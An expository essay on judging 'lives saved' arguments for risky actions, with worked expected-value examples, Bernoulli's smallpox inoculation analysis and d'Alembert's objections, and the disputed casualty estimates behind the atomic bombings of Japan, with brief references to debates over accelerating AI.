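# Projected Lives Saved as a Justification for High-Risk Action

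## What the argument claims and what has to be checked

A lives-saved argument is a defence of a dangerous action on the ground that it will probably prevent more deaths than it causes. Physicians made the argument for smallpox inoculation, American leaders made it for the atomic bombings of Japan, and supporters of self-driving cars make it for allowing them on the road well before they are perfect. People now make it about artificial intelligence. In a manifesto published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*).

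Taken alone, that sentence is a forecast. Getting from it to a conclusion about what anyone should do takes several more premises, and they are the same whether the subject is a vaccine, a bomb or a computer program:

1. A threat will kill people if things go on as they are.
2. The action will prevent some of those deaths.
3. The action may itself kill people, but fewer, on average, than it saves.
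4. No other available course would leave fewer people dead.
5. An action that leaves fewer people dead than any available alternative is worth its risk.

These premises imply that the action is worth its risk. The last premise is a moral claim and the others are factual, though some of the factual ones are very hard to check. Short versions of the argument tend to leave out the added risk and the alternatives, and critics focus on those omissions. A columnist at Fortune (2023), replying to Andreessen, asked about the lives that AI might end and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine. The second question matters as much as the first, since a slowdown that spared medical research would presumably cause fewer deaths than a general one.

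### The formula and a worked example

Nobody can identify saved lives directly, because a person who would have died without the action looks like everyone else who is alive. Every count of lives saved is therefore a difference between two totals, one of which is always counterfactual because it describes what would have happened without the action. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example of an umbrella. Claiming that the umbrella kept someone dry means claiming that the person would have got wet without it, or at least would have been more likely to.

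For a decision that still lies ahead, the sum is

$$\text{expected lives saved} = E[\text{deaths under the best available alternative}] - E[\text{deaths under the action}]$$

The *E* stands for expected value, which is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a plan has a nine-in-ten chance of saving 100 people and a one-in-ten chance of killing 500. Its expected lives saved are 90 minus 50, or 40. But the plan will either save 100 people or kill 500, and will never save exactly 40. Someone who dreads the second outcome can reject the plan without making an arithmetic mistake.

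Now take 1,000 patients with a disease that will kill 100 of them if they go untreated. A treatment halves those deaths but kills 10 patients itself. Researchers are also working on a safer version. Waiting for it costs 5 deaths first; it then halves the remaining 95 and kills 2. (The half-deaths in the table are averages over many such groups.)

| Course | Deaths while waiting | Later deaths from the disease | Deaths from the treatment | Total |
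|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Treat now | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wait for the safer version | 5 | 47.5 | 2 | 54.5 |

Treating now saves 40 more lives than doing nothing and 5.5 fewer than waiting. A doctor who wanted to treat everyone today could truthfully cite the 40, but that comparison with doing nothing is no reason to treat today rather than later.

### Seven checks

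Someone faced with a lives-saved argument can test it by working through these questions in order:

1. Is the risk smaller than the gain, when both are in the same units?
2. What is the alternative?
3. Where do the probabilities come from?
4. How many deaths would a delay really cause?
5. Do people who may never exist count?
6. Does this actor's effort change the outcome?
7. Who bears the risk?

Comparing risk and gain is harder than the table makes it look, because a count of lives treats every rescue as equal. Suppose the disease mostly kills the old, and the 50 patients whom the treatment rescues gain 5 years each, while the 10 whom it kills are young and lose 40 years each. The treatment then saves 40 lives on balance, but it destroys 400 life-years to gain 250, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Health economists often weight each year by how good it is, which gives the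 quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. There is a good case for counting years, since saving a life only postpones a death.

Timing also complicates matters. Many dangerous actions bring a burst of risk now in return for a lower mortality hazard later, meaning a lower chance per year that a living person dies. If the hazard stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 2.5% a year means 40 more years. (Real hazards rise with age.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case about AI on this kind of exchange. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The untreated disease is unlikely to kill on any one day, but the risk accumulates. The operation concentrates a much larger risk into a few hours and offers survivors years of better health. In this analogy,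 the operation stands for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

The result in the 1,000-patient example depended on the alternative to treatment, and "doing nothing" is often the wrong alternative to use, partly because conditions change even if nobody acts. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), tells its analysts to compare a proposed rule with a baseline, which it defines as the "best assessment of the way the world would evolve" without the rule. This baseline is a projection that includes changes in technology, prices, behaviour and existing policy, and it should reflect the likely course of events, not outliers. If the patients' disease were already declining and would kill only 70 of them without treatment, 45 would die with treatment (35 from the disease and 10 from the treatment), so the treatment would save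 25 lives. A doctor who relied on last year's figures would claim 40.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, makes the same point about what it calls business as usual, in which people and organisations go on pursuing their aims with whatever means they have. Officials who overstate its costs and risks make a proposal look better than it is, and officials who understate them make it look worse. Opponents of an action are as prone to this error as its supporters. Bostrom accuses some critics of AI of writing as if the choice lay "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", when people who forgo superintelligence go on dying of disease and old age.

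Even a well-made forecast of business as usual can be the wrong baseline for a decision. Suppose the doctors would send everyone home if they rejected the treatment, so the forecast without it is 100 deaths. They could still wait for the safer version, so the best available alternative is still 54.5 deaths. The 100 is the right baseline for a historian working out how many lives the treatment saved, but the doctors have yet to choose, so they need to compare the treatment with the 54.5. Medicine has long considered alternatives as well as inaction. *Threshold‐crossing* (Eichler, Bloechl‐Daum and colleagues, 2016) describes the counterfactual for a new drug as the outcome with no treatment or with a different treatment that already works. Under *The Green Book*, a shortlist should have about five options, including business as usual, the minimum that would meet the objective, and more and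 less ambitious versions of the favoured plan. Bostrom's paper opens with a model that allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never, but its later models also allow waiting for a safer launch while people continue to die.

The alternative used for comparison also has to be available. A course of action is not available if it depends on the cooperation of people who will refuse, and a critic who compares a risky action with such a course biases the comparison against the risky action.

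The counterfactual is still hard to know, because nobody sees what would have happened to a particular patient on the other treatment. Eichler and colleagues explain that a randomised trial addresses this by comparing average outcomes in two groups that random assignment has made similar. They also allow for "parachute cases", in which the outcome without the intervention is so well understood, and the difference so large, that a trial is unnecessary. Most contested lives-saved arguments have neither kind of support. For example, nobody can observe how the war with Japan would have ended without the atomic bombs, and there will be no control group for superintelligence.

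That leaves the probabilities resting on judgement, and a useful way to handle a doubtful judgement is to ask how wrong it could be before the decision changed. *The Green Book* calls the tipping point a switching value. In the patients' case the obvious doubt is whether the safer version will ever arrive. If it does not, the doctors will have lost 5 patients to the wait and must then fall back on the old treatment, for a total of 62.5 deaths. With a probability *p* that the safer version arrives, the expected toll of waiting is

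$$54.5\,p + 62.5\,(1-p) = 62.5 - 8p$$

which is lower than 60 whenever *p* is above about 31%. So the doctors can stop arguing about the 40 lives and argue about whether the researchers have a better than 31% chance of success. The length of the wait has a switching value too: if the safer version is certain to come, waiting remains the better course until the wait itself costs 16 deaths.

A switching value shows which estimate matters but doesn't supply that estimate. *The Green Book* describes a proven tendency for appraisals to be too optimistic, and it instructs officials to correct for this by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit. A company or ministry that forecasts how many lives its own project will save needs this correction at least as much.

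Advocates of speed rely heavily on the deaths that occur because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. These deaths are easy to overcount. Five patients die during the wait for the safer treatment, but the delay adds only 2.5 deaths, because the treatment fails half the people it is meant to save and would have failed half of those five. In total, 54.5 patients die with the wait, compared with 52 if the safer version were ready today. The same caution applies to the largest figure in the debate about AI. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, but a day's delay would add that many deaths only if the technology stopped every death from the moment it arrived.

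The calculations so far have included only people who are already alive. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* roughly describes the intuition behind this view as the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Someone who is never born cannot be worse off. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, including people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. The Encyclopedia gives total utilitarianism as the standard example. On that theory, the best choice is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, no matter whose it is.

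The two views hardly differ for the 1,000 patients, but they diverge when an action might kill everyone. On the person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is the lives of about eight billion people. That is terrible but finite, and a large enough gain for those same people could outweigh a small chance of it. The impersonal view also counts the loss of all the generations that would have followed, so even a tiny chance of extinction may be too much. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the other for later work. In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors, which would have to be included before anyone could say which timeline is best all things considered.

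An action can do good and yet make little difference when a particular person takes it. *The Green Book* separates deadweight, the outcomes that would have occurred without any intervention, from additionality, the outcomes that occur because of it. If another hospital is ready to give the same patients the same treatment next week, a doctor who rushes to give it today can claim only the benefit of treating them a week earlier, not 40 lives saved. The deaths attributable to her decision shrink in the same way, because the other hospital would have caused them too. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a poor argument for going first, since it reduces the benefits she can claim as well as the harms she is responsible for.

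Finally, the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Of the 1,000 patients, 900 would have survived the disease without treatment. Unless the treatment is deadliest for the sickest, most of the 10 people it kills will come from those 900, and they will have died for the benefit of others. Economists use the term "standing" for part of this problem, the question of whose gains and losses an analysis counts. The EPA requires analysts who count a group's benefits to count its costs too, and vice versa, so they may not, for example, include benefits to foreigners and ignore the costs to them. *The Green Book* also calls for analysis of how costs, benefits and risks fall on different groups, because the total can hide a bad distribution. On superintelligence, Bostrom concedes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an early launch, while the young and comfortable have reason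 to wait. Even if every number in a projection is right, the action can still be wrong, for instance because the people it endangers never agreed to it.

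## Comparing an immediate risk with a longer life: smallpox inoculation

The 1,000 patients of the worked example are imaginary, but parents in eighteenth-century Europe faced much the same choice. Smallpox killed about one in seven or eight of the people who caught it, most of them children, and left the survivors immune for life. Inoculation, or variolation, meant giving a healthy person smallpox on purpose. The inoculator put matter from a smallpox sore into the skin, and the patient usually had a mild case and was immune afterwards. Sometimes the patient died. (Vaccination, which uses a different and much safer virus, came only in 1796.)

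Inoculation was established in China and India before it reached Europe. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) dates its arrival in England to 1721, when Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the English ambassador to Constantinople, brought it from Turkey. The French held back for decades. *Mathematics and Smallpox* (Körner) quotes Voltaire as saying that people on the Continent thought the English were fools to give their children smallpox to prevent it, and madmen to accept a certain illness for fear of an uncertain one. Charles-Marie de La Condamine, who campaigned for inoculation in France, replied in 1754 that this was "a matter of calculation" (quoted in Rusnock, 2009, *The Limits of Calculation*).

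### The death counts

The simplest calculation compared the death rate from inoculation with the death rate from natural smallpox. The physician James Jurin published such a comparison for Britain in the 1720s, and yearly counts showed that the rate for inoculation was eight to ten times lower, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Bernoulli, Jurin and the math behind smallpox* (2018).

That ratio overstates the advantage of inoculation because the two groups were not alike. An inoculator could turn away a sickly child and wait for an epidemic to pass. English practitioners had also come to delay the operation until about age five, when a child had survived the worst dangers of infancy. Natural smallpox infected people regardless of their age or health. The natural death rate also covers only those who caught the disease, and someone deciding about inoculation might never catch it.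 Burial lists recorded smallpox as the cause of about one death in 13 or 14, so a newborn's lifetime risk of dying from it was closer to that than to one in eight.

A third difficulty is that some patients would have died that month anyway. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who had trained as a doctor, used this to defend inoculation in *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, an address of April 1760. London's inoculation hospital had lost one patient in 593 over four years, and he calculated that about one in 661 ordinary four-year-olds died every fortnight. He suggested that inoculation might therefore have killed nobody. The reasoning is ingenious but too generous to inoculation. The hospital treated people of all ages, as he acknowledged, and if it screened out the sick, its patients should have died less often than average.

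Selection probably explains some of the gap between the two death rates, but it can hardly explain all of it, since one death in 13 is about 45 times the rate of one in 593.

### Bernoulli's calculation

Comparing death rates still leaves out when people die. The risk from inoculation is immediate, while smallpox may not arrive for years, so Bernoulli wanted to know how much life inoculation would add on average. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) presents his memoir in English with a modern commentary.

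Bernoulli began with a life table, which lists how many people from one group of births are still alive at each age. He used one that the astronomer Edmund Halley had compiled from records in Breslau. Halley's table started with 1,000 children aged one, so Bernoulli guessed that there had been 1,300 births. Of those 1,300 children, 565 reached the age of 25.

Nobody had recorded how many people of each age had already had smallpox, so he made two assumptions. Each year, one in eight of those who had never had the disease would catch it, and one in eight of those who caught it would die. Both rates were the same at every age. If *P* people are alive at age *x*, these assumptions give the number *s* who have never had smallpox:

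$$s = \frac{8P}{7e^{x/8}+1}$$

In Bernoulli's calculation, all 1,300 newborns could catch smallpox, as could 896 of the 1,000 children who survived to age one. An average of about 1,098 children were therefore susceptible during the first year, of whom 137 caught smallpox and 17 died of it. Without smallpox, 1,017 children would have reached their first birthday. Other diseases killed 13.3% of the children in the second year, so Bernoulli subtracted 13.3% from the 1,017 as well, and he repeated this for each later year.

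The last step matters because a child whom inoculation saves from smallpox can still die of something else. By the age of 24, smallpox had killed 98 of the original 1,300, but without the disease only 80 more people would have been alive at that age.

Adding up all the years lived and dividing by 1,300 gives an average life of 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without it. Bernoulli then accounted for the risk of the operation by assuming that inoculation at birth would kill one child in 200, which he considered the very worst case. This reduced the average by less than two months, leaving a gain of three years.

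| Age | Alive with smallpox | Alive without smallpox | Alive if inoculation kills 1 in 200 | Alive if inoculation kills 1 in 9.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,294 | 1,162 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 1,012 | 909 |
| 5 | 732 | 780 | 776 | 697 |
| 15 | 628 | 705 | 701 | 630 |
| 25 | 565 | 644 | 641 | 576 |
| Average life | 26 y 7 m | 29 y 9 m | 29 y 7 m | 26 y 7 m |

The last column holds his switching value. The 1,300 children live 34,605 years between them with smallpox and 38,706 without it, so the average gain disappears when the risk of inoculation is

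$$1-\frac{34{,}605}{38{,}706} \approx 10.6\%$$

or one in 9.43. That is about 21 times the risk he had assumed. He could be badly wrong about the danger of the operation and still be right to recommend it.

At that limit, inoculation would kill 138 of the 1,300 newborns to prevent about 100 deaths from smallpox. It would cause more deaths than it prevented, but the life-years lost and saved would be equal, because smallpox tended to kill children who had already survived part of infancy and who lost about 40 years each, while a newborn killed by inoculation lost about 30. Someone counting lives should therefore accept a risk of up to one in 13, and someone counting life-years a risk of up to one in 9.43. The actual risk was far below both, so nobody needed to settle which unit was right.

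Bernoulli also argued that society would gain even if inoculation killed one in 9.43, because the inoculated group would have as many survivors as the uninoculated group by age 15 and more after that, and the loss would fall only on "children useless to the State". Unlike his argument about average life, this one gives a child's years little weight until the child can work, and it measures the benefit to the king.

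### D'Alembert's objections

Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a mathematician and the scientific editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, attacked the calculation before the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. Fressoz (2025), in *Variole retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination*, retells one of his examples. In d'Alembert's hypothetical world, nobody lives past 100 and smallpox is the only fatal disease. It kills the same number of people each year, so the average life is 50 years. Inoculation kills one infant in five and guarantees the others 100 years, which raises the average to 80. The state would gain greatly, but d'Alembert doubted that any citizen would be brave or rash enough to take the risk.

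In *On the Duration of Life*, d'Alembert gives the extreme example of a lottery that kills half the players at once and lets the rest live to 100, which gives each player a life expectancy of 50 years. Almost anyone whose ordinary life expectancy is less than 50 years would refuse to play, even though playing would raise it. Ordinary life spreads the risk of death over a long time instead of concentrating it in one moment, and d'Alembert complained that everyone who did these calculations had ignored this difference.

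D'Alembert then applied this to inoculation. Suppose it carries a one-in-300 risk of death within a month. On the usual calculation, a person who expects to live another 26 years 7 months gives up a three-hundredth of that, or about one month, in exchange for three years. D'Alembert thought the loss should count for more because the danger is so close, and the gain for less because the extra years come at the end of life, when the person may be old and infirm. He thought one could only make "always vague & little satisfying" hypotheses about how large these corrections should be.

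D'Alembert was right that equal averages can hide very unequal prospects, but he was wrong to describe what inoculation offered a child as three extra years in old age. Most inoculated children gained nothing, because smallpox would never have killed them, and about one in 13 gained some 40 years. The benefit also came quickly. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a child who had not had smallpox ran a one-in-64 risk of dying from it each year, so waiting about four months was as dangerous as an operation that killed one in 200. In d'Alembert's imaginary world, smallpox takes 20 years to kill as many people as inoculation kills on the first day. His example is repellent largely for that reason, and it is very different from the choice parents faced.

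Later methods can express both of his corrections. Discounting gives each future year a little less weight than the one before. A rate of 5% a year is just enough to make inoculation the worse choice in the imaginary world, but when applied to Bernoulli's life table, it only lowers the highest acceptable risk from about one in 9 to about one in 12. Risk aversion, a preference for safer prospects over riskier ones with the same average, addresses the lottery. If a person values a lifespan by the square root of its length, 50 guaranteed years score 7.1, while an even chance of 100 years or immediate death scores 5. Bernoulli himself had proposed something similar for money in 1738. Models of when to launch advanced AI use both discounting and risk aversion.

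Neither method determines how steep the discount or how strong the aversion should be, so d'Alembert's remark about vague hypotheses still applies. The conflict between state and citizen also remains, because a better formula for one person's prospects does not settle whether a government may impose them on someone else.

In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, d'Alembert sensibly prefers a one-in-two chance of 1,000 écus to a one-in-2,000 chance of a million, although the average winnings are equal. But some of his other objections were unsound. He also doubted the standard rules for calculating probabilities, and had once put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at two-thirds, when it is three-quarters. This is a famous error, according to *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics*.

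### How much the thin data mattered

Bernoulli admitted that he knew the two crucial rates, infection and fatality, "only very superficially". Some epidemics killed more than a third of those they infected and others one in 40. A doctor he trusted told him that scarcely one patient in 20 had died in the outbreak in Basel, his own city. His figures on infection, fatality and the safety of inoculation came from La Condamine, a leading advocate of inoculation.

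Dietz and Heesterbeek make it easy to see how much these doubts matter. They derive the gain in life expectancy from the fatality of the disease, *c*, and the share of living people who have never had it, *x*, which is 19% on Bernoulli's figures. From their formula, the highest acceptable risk of inoculation is

$$\frac{c(1-x)}{1-cx}$$

With Bernoulli's fatality rate of one in eight, this comes to about one in 10, close to his own answer. With the Basel figure of one in 20, it falls to roughly one in 24, which is still about eight times the risk he assumed for the operation.

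Age is a more awkward problem. Using later records from Verona and The Hague, Dietz and Heesterbeek estimate that the rate of infection peaked at around age seven and that the disease was least deadly at around 15. If babies seldom caught smallpox, inoculating them at birth gained less in the first months than Bernoulli's table suggests. It might then have been better to compare inoculating at birth with inoculating a year later, rather than with never inoculating. Bernoulli himself wrote that if experience showed that infants were much less exposed in their first year, parents should wait until the child turned one.

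Besides his criticisms, D'Alembert offered his own method, which requires only the number of deaths from a disease at each age, not an estimate of how many people have caught it. Dietz and Heesterbeek consider it the more widely applicable way of removing one cause of death from a life table. Later researchers have used it for cancer and heart disease.

### Why inoculation is a favourable case

Few lives-saved arguments have been as strong as the one for smallpox inoculation. Smallpox kept returning, so people could see that the inoculated stayed well. Doctors could also count deaths among new patients each year, so they would have noticed a mistake about the risk while they could still stop. The person in danger, or a parent, usually made the choice, and that person benefited if it went well. D'Alembert's nervous citizen could refuse. Even so, France moved slowly, and the Paris Faculty of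 Medicine did not grant inoculation what Hektoen International (2021) calls "quasi-toleration" until 1768.

Inoculated patients could infect neighbours who had not consented to the risk. Bernoulli's answer, as described in Bernoulli and Blower, was that universal inoculation would cut the spread of infection by a factor of 32. He based this figure on the assumption that patients with fewer sores were less contagious. He was also willing to inoculate children without their parents' consent. To convince the public, he proposed inoculating the children in an orphans' hospital and publishing the results every year. The only drawback he foresaw was that frightened mothers might leave fewer babies there at first, but he expected the numbers to recover by the third year.

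## Deciding what would have happened otherwise: the atomic bombings of Japan

Doctors who doubted Bernoulli's figures could go on inoculating people and count how many died. Nobody can rerun August 1945. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Defenders of the bombings have argued ever since that an invasion of Japan would have killed far more people, and the number they cite most often is half a million American dead. (The Americans had started work on the bomb for fear that Germany would build one first, but Germany surrendered in May.)

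The number of people the bombs killed is uncertain. The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?* gives about 140,000 deaths for Hiroshima, following a Japanese count, and 70,000 for Nagasaki. Stars and Stripes (2025) puts the combined toll at more than 150,000 and mentions estimates of nearly twice that. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020) that the true number is probably "fundamentally unknowable". The New Atlantis figures total 210,000, which is near the middle of the Stars and Stripes range and reasonable to use in calculations.

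### The estimates

In the summer of 1945, American forces were preparing to invade Japan in two stages, landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands, on 1 November and on the plain around Tokyo about four months later. In June, President Truman wanted to know how many men would be lost. The former CIA official Douglas MacEachin recounts in the CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan* that Truman's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, told the service chiefs that the president would decide with the aim of "economizing to the maximum extent possible in the loss of American lives". The Joint War Plans Committee, which drafted the chiefs' plans, gave its answer in *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (1945).

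That was one of many estimates. In the table below, Hoover's, Churchill's and Groves's figures come from The New Atlantis, and Shockley's comes from a memo quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2009). The historian Peter Kuznick gives Stimson's figure, and LobeLog's *America's Hiroshima and Nagasaki 70 Years Later* gives the one in Truman's memoirs. The rest come from MacEachin's study.

| Date | Author | Purpose | American losses | Counts |
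|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1945 | Herbert Hoover, former president | Memo warning Truman about an invasion | 500,000 to 1 million | Dead |
| June 1945 | Joint War Plans Committee | Briefing for Truman | 25,000 to 46,000, depending on the plan | Dead |
| June 1945 | General MacArthur's staff | Planning the first 90 days on Kyushu | 105,050 | All battle casualties |
| July 1945 | William Shockley, physicist | Proposal for more research on casualties | 400,000 to 800,000 | Dead |
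| After the bombings | Winston Churchill | Defence of the bombings | 1 million, plus 200,000 from other Allied countries | Dead |
| After the bombings | General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | Comment on Churchill's figure | Just under 1 million | Dead |
| 1947 | Henry Stimson, wartime secretary of war | Magazine article defending the decision | Over 1 million | All casualties |
| 1953 | Truman | Letter to an Air Force historian | 250,000 to 1 million | All casualties |
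| 1955 | Truman | Memoirs | 500,000 | Dead |

The last column matters because "casualties" means the dead, the wounded and the missing together. The Joint War Plans Committee expected between 132,500 and 220,000 casualties, of whom about one in five would die. Anyone who mistakes casualties for deaths overstates the deaths roughly fivefold. Critics of the bombing make the opposite mistake of treating deaths as total casualties. An article by Reader Supported News calls a toll of a million ludicrous because total American casualties in the whole war were 405,000, but that figure counts only the dead. Total casualties were approaching 1.23 million by July 1945, according to *Operation Downfall* by the military historian D. M. Giangreco (1995).

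The purpose of an estimate can suggest which way it might be wrong. Officers who want a president to approve their plan have a reason to keep their estimate of losses low. The New Atlantis reports the historian Robert Newman's charge that Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the invasion, played down the expected losses. When the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, asked about his staff's estimate of 105,050 casualties, MacArthur replied that the staff had been cautious and that real losses would be far lower. Supply officers tend to estimate high, since it is better to have spare hospital beds than too few. Medical planners allowed for 394,859 casualties in the first 120 days, and an Army forecast of March 1945, which American Heritage describes, allowed for 720,000 replacement soldiers, though neither number was a prediction of deaths.

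### How the planners reached their numbers

Most of the wartime estimates scaled up the losses of earlier battles. In August 1944, planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the ratio of deaths in the battle of Saipan, where about one American had died for every seven Japanese soldiers. They estimated that at that rate, half a million Americans might die defeating Japan on its own soil. This implies that about 3.5 million Japanese soldiers would fight to the death.

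By June 1945, planners had more battles to choose from, and the ratios differed widely. An Army staff paper compared American casualties with the number of Japanese killed or captured. The ratio was 1 to 5 on Luzon, in the Philippines, 1 to 2 on Okinawa, and 1 to 1.25 on Iwo Jima.

The size of the Japanese garrison was just as uncertain. Marshall told Truman on 18 June to expect 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu by the date of the invasion. American codebreakers then found one new division after another, and by August the estimate was about 600,000. Japanese documents obtained after the war showed that the real number was 900,000. Multiplying each garrison by each ratio gives the American casualties, on the assumption that the invaders would have to kill or capture every defender:

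| Ratio from | 350,000 defenders | 600,000 defenders | 900,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 70,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Okinawa | 175,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 280,000 | 480,000 | 720,000 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although every ratio comes from a real battle and every garrison size comes from an official source. The assumption behind the table is probably too pessimistic, since the Americans planned to seize only the southern part of the island. MacEachin found no record that anyone revised the casualty estimates after codebreakers found the extra divisions.

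Even 720,000 casualties would mean only about 144,000 dead, if one in five died. Half a million dead would mean 2.5 million casualties, and the Americans would have had to kill or capture five million Japanese at Okinawa's ratio, or about three million at Iwo Jima's. Japan's whole army had 4,965,000 regular troops, according to Correll, and many of them were in China and Manchuria. So the highest estimates make sense only if the fighting had gone on across Japan for a very long time, or if civilians had joined in on a huge scale. Shockley thought the Americans would probably have to kill at least 5 to 10 million Japanese.

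Leahy used another method at the meeting on 18 June. He said the Americans had lost 35% of their force on Okinawa, and that the same percentage would give a realistic estimate for Kyushu. Marshall put the force for Kyushu at 766,700, which would mean about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes don't record anyone making this calculation. But only about 350,000 of those troops were going to land in the invasion, and 35% of them is about 122,000.

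The Joint War Plans Committee called its figures an "educated guess" and said it would be difficult to predict whether Kyushu would be more like Okinawa or more like Leyte, where the ratio had been one to 4.6. Senior planners deleted the figures from the paper before the meeting. Truman heard instead that losses in the first 30 days should not exceed the roughly 31,000 casualties suffered on Luzon.

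Giangreco thinks almost all the official estimates were too low, because they assumed the invasion would go to plan. MacArthur had expected to take Leyte with four divisions and to have eight air groups flying from it within 45 days. After 60 days he had nine divisions there and only a fraction of the aircraft. In October 1945 a typhoon hit Okinawa, where the invasion force would have been gathering. American analysts thought it would have delayed the Kyushu landing by up to 45 days, and Giangreco argues that the landing near Tokyo would then have slipped into April, when the rice fields were flooded and tanks could barely move. These are good reasons to expect a worse result than the planners did, but they don't show that it would have been ten times worse.

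### Whether anyone expected half a million deaths

Rufus Miles, a retired civil servant, and the historian Barton Bernstein argued in the 1980s that the half-million figure was invented after the war. Bernstein made the argument in his article *A Post-War Myth* (1986). According to *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, a 1985 reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, Bernstein estimated that the bombings saved 40,000 to 50,000 American lives, and perhaps as few as 20,000.

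The best evidence for their side is the history of Truman's 1953 letter to an Air Force historian who had asked him about the decision. Truman wrote in his draft that Marshall had told him an invasion would cause at least 250,000 casualties, which was close to the Joint War Plans Committee's highest total. His staff then added that there might have been as many as a million, so that the letter would not appear to contradict Stimson's article. Two years later, in his memoirs, Truman put the expected deaths at half a million.

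Stimson's million has a doubtful origin too. Reader Supported News quotes the historians Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, who wrote in 2005 that the article's ghostwriter, McGeorge Bundy, had later confessed to making the number up. The confession is reported second-hand by two opponents of the bombing, so it deserves some caution. John Emery and Anna Pluff go further in *What “Oppenheimer” Misses About The Decision to Drop the Bomb*, accusing the Truman administration of a publicity campaign to inflate the numbers.

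The number of lives the bombings were said to have saved kept growing after Truman's memoirs, although no new evidence had shown that the Japanese army was larger. Kuznick cites President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1991 that the decision had spared millions of American lives, and a crew member from the Nagasaki raid, who in 1995 put the total at six million, five million of them Japanese.

On the other side, Giangreco and others have shown that high figures were circulating before the bombs fell. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* summarises his 2003 article. Historians already knew that Hoover had sent Truman a memo in May 1945 warning of 500,000 to a million American deaths, but Bernstein maintained that there was no proof Truman had seen it. Giangreco found documents in the Truman Library showing that the president had read it and ordered his senior advisers to write analyses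 of it and then discuss it with him. Giangreco says none of these civilians "batted an eye" at the number.

This refutes the claim that nobody thought of such figures until after the war, but it does not show that Truman or his generals believed them. Civilian advisers did not endorse the number by leaving it unchallenged, and the officers planning the invasion had estimated less than a tenth of it. Giangreco also argues that Marshall could well have given Truman a range of 250,000 to a million at the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders in July. MacEachin calls this sort of interpretation reasonable but conjectural. The fairest conclusion is that Truman saw both the large estimates and much smaller ones in 1945, and that after the war he and his colleagues presented the large ones as the expert opinion of the time.

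Wellerstein questions whether the casualty estimates had much to do with the decision. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), he argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and he rejects the familiar story that Truman weighed it against an invasion and chose the lesser evil. Others would not go that far, but the dates make it hard to believe that there was a careful comparison. A committee under Stimson recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The casualty discussion of 18 June was about whether to invade Kyushu, and MacEachin concludes that the decision to use the bomb had in practice been made before Truman reached Potsdam. MacEachin still thinks that the leaders wanted to avoid the losses of an invasion. They also hoped to limit Soviet influence after the war and to avoid an argument over the terms of surrender.

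The bombs may have saved many lives even if those who ordered them never estimated how many, so Truman's motives and the number of lives saved are separate subjects. The history matters when someone offers a figure as evidence of what experts believed. A person defending a past decision knows how it turned out, has a reputation to protect and will never see the forecast tested. It is sensible to ask for a document from before the event, find out whether it counts deaths or casualties, and check whether anyone responsible for getting the number right accepted it. Hoover's memo predates the bombings. The figure of half a million in Truman's memoirs fails all three checks if Marshall is supposed to be the source.

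### What the Americans could have done instead

The bombs probably killed fewer people than an invasion would have, even on the lowest official estimate. The Joint War Plans Committee estimated 132,500 American casualties, including 25,000 dead, for the plan with the fewest losses. At Okinawa's ratio of Japanese to American losses, about 265,000 Japanese soldiers would also have been lost, nearly all of them killed. The total would be about 290,000 deaths, excluding civilians, compared with 210,000 from the bombs. Iwo Jima's ratio gives about 190,000, again excluding civilians. Defenders of the bombing could therefore win the comparison with an invasion without claiming half a million American dead, but they had to show that an invasion would otherwise have happened.

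Without the atomic bomb, the United States might have invaded somewhere other than Kyushu, or waited. Admiral Ernest King and General Henry Arnold, who led the Navy and the Army Air Forces, had long believed that blockade and bombing could force a surrender. On 4 August the Joint War Plans Committee recommended that commanders prepare plans for other targets because of the Japanese build-up on Kyushu, and the Joint Chiefs were about to discuss this when the first bomb fell.

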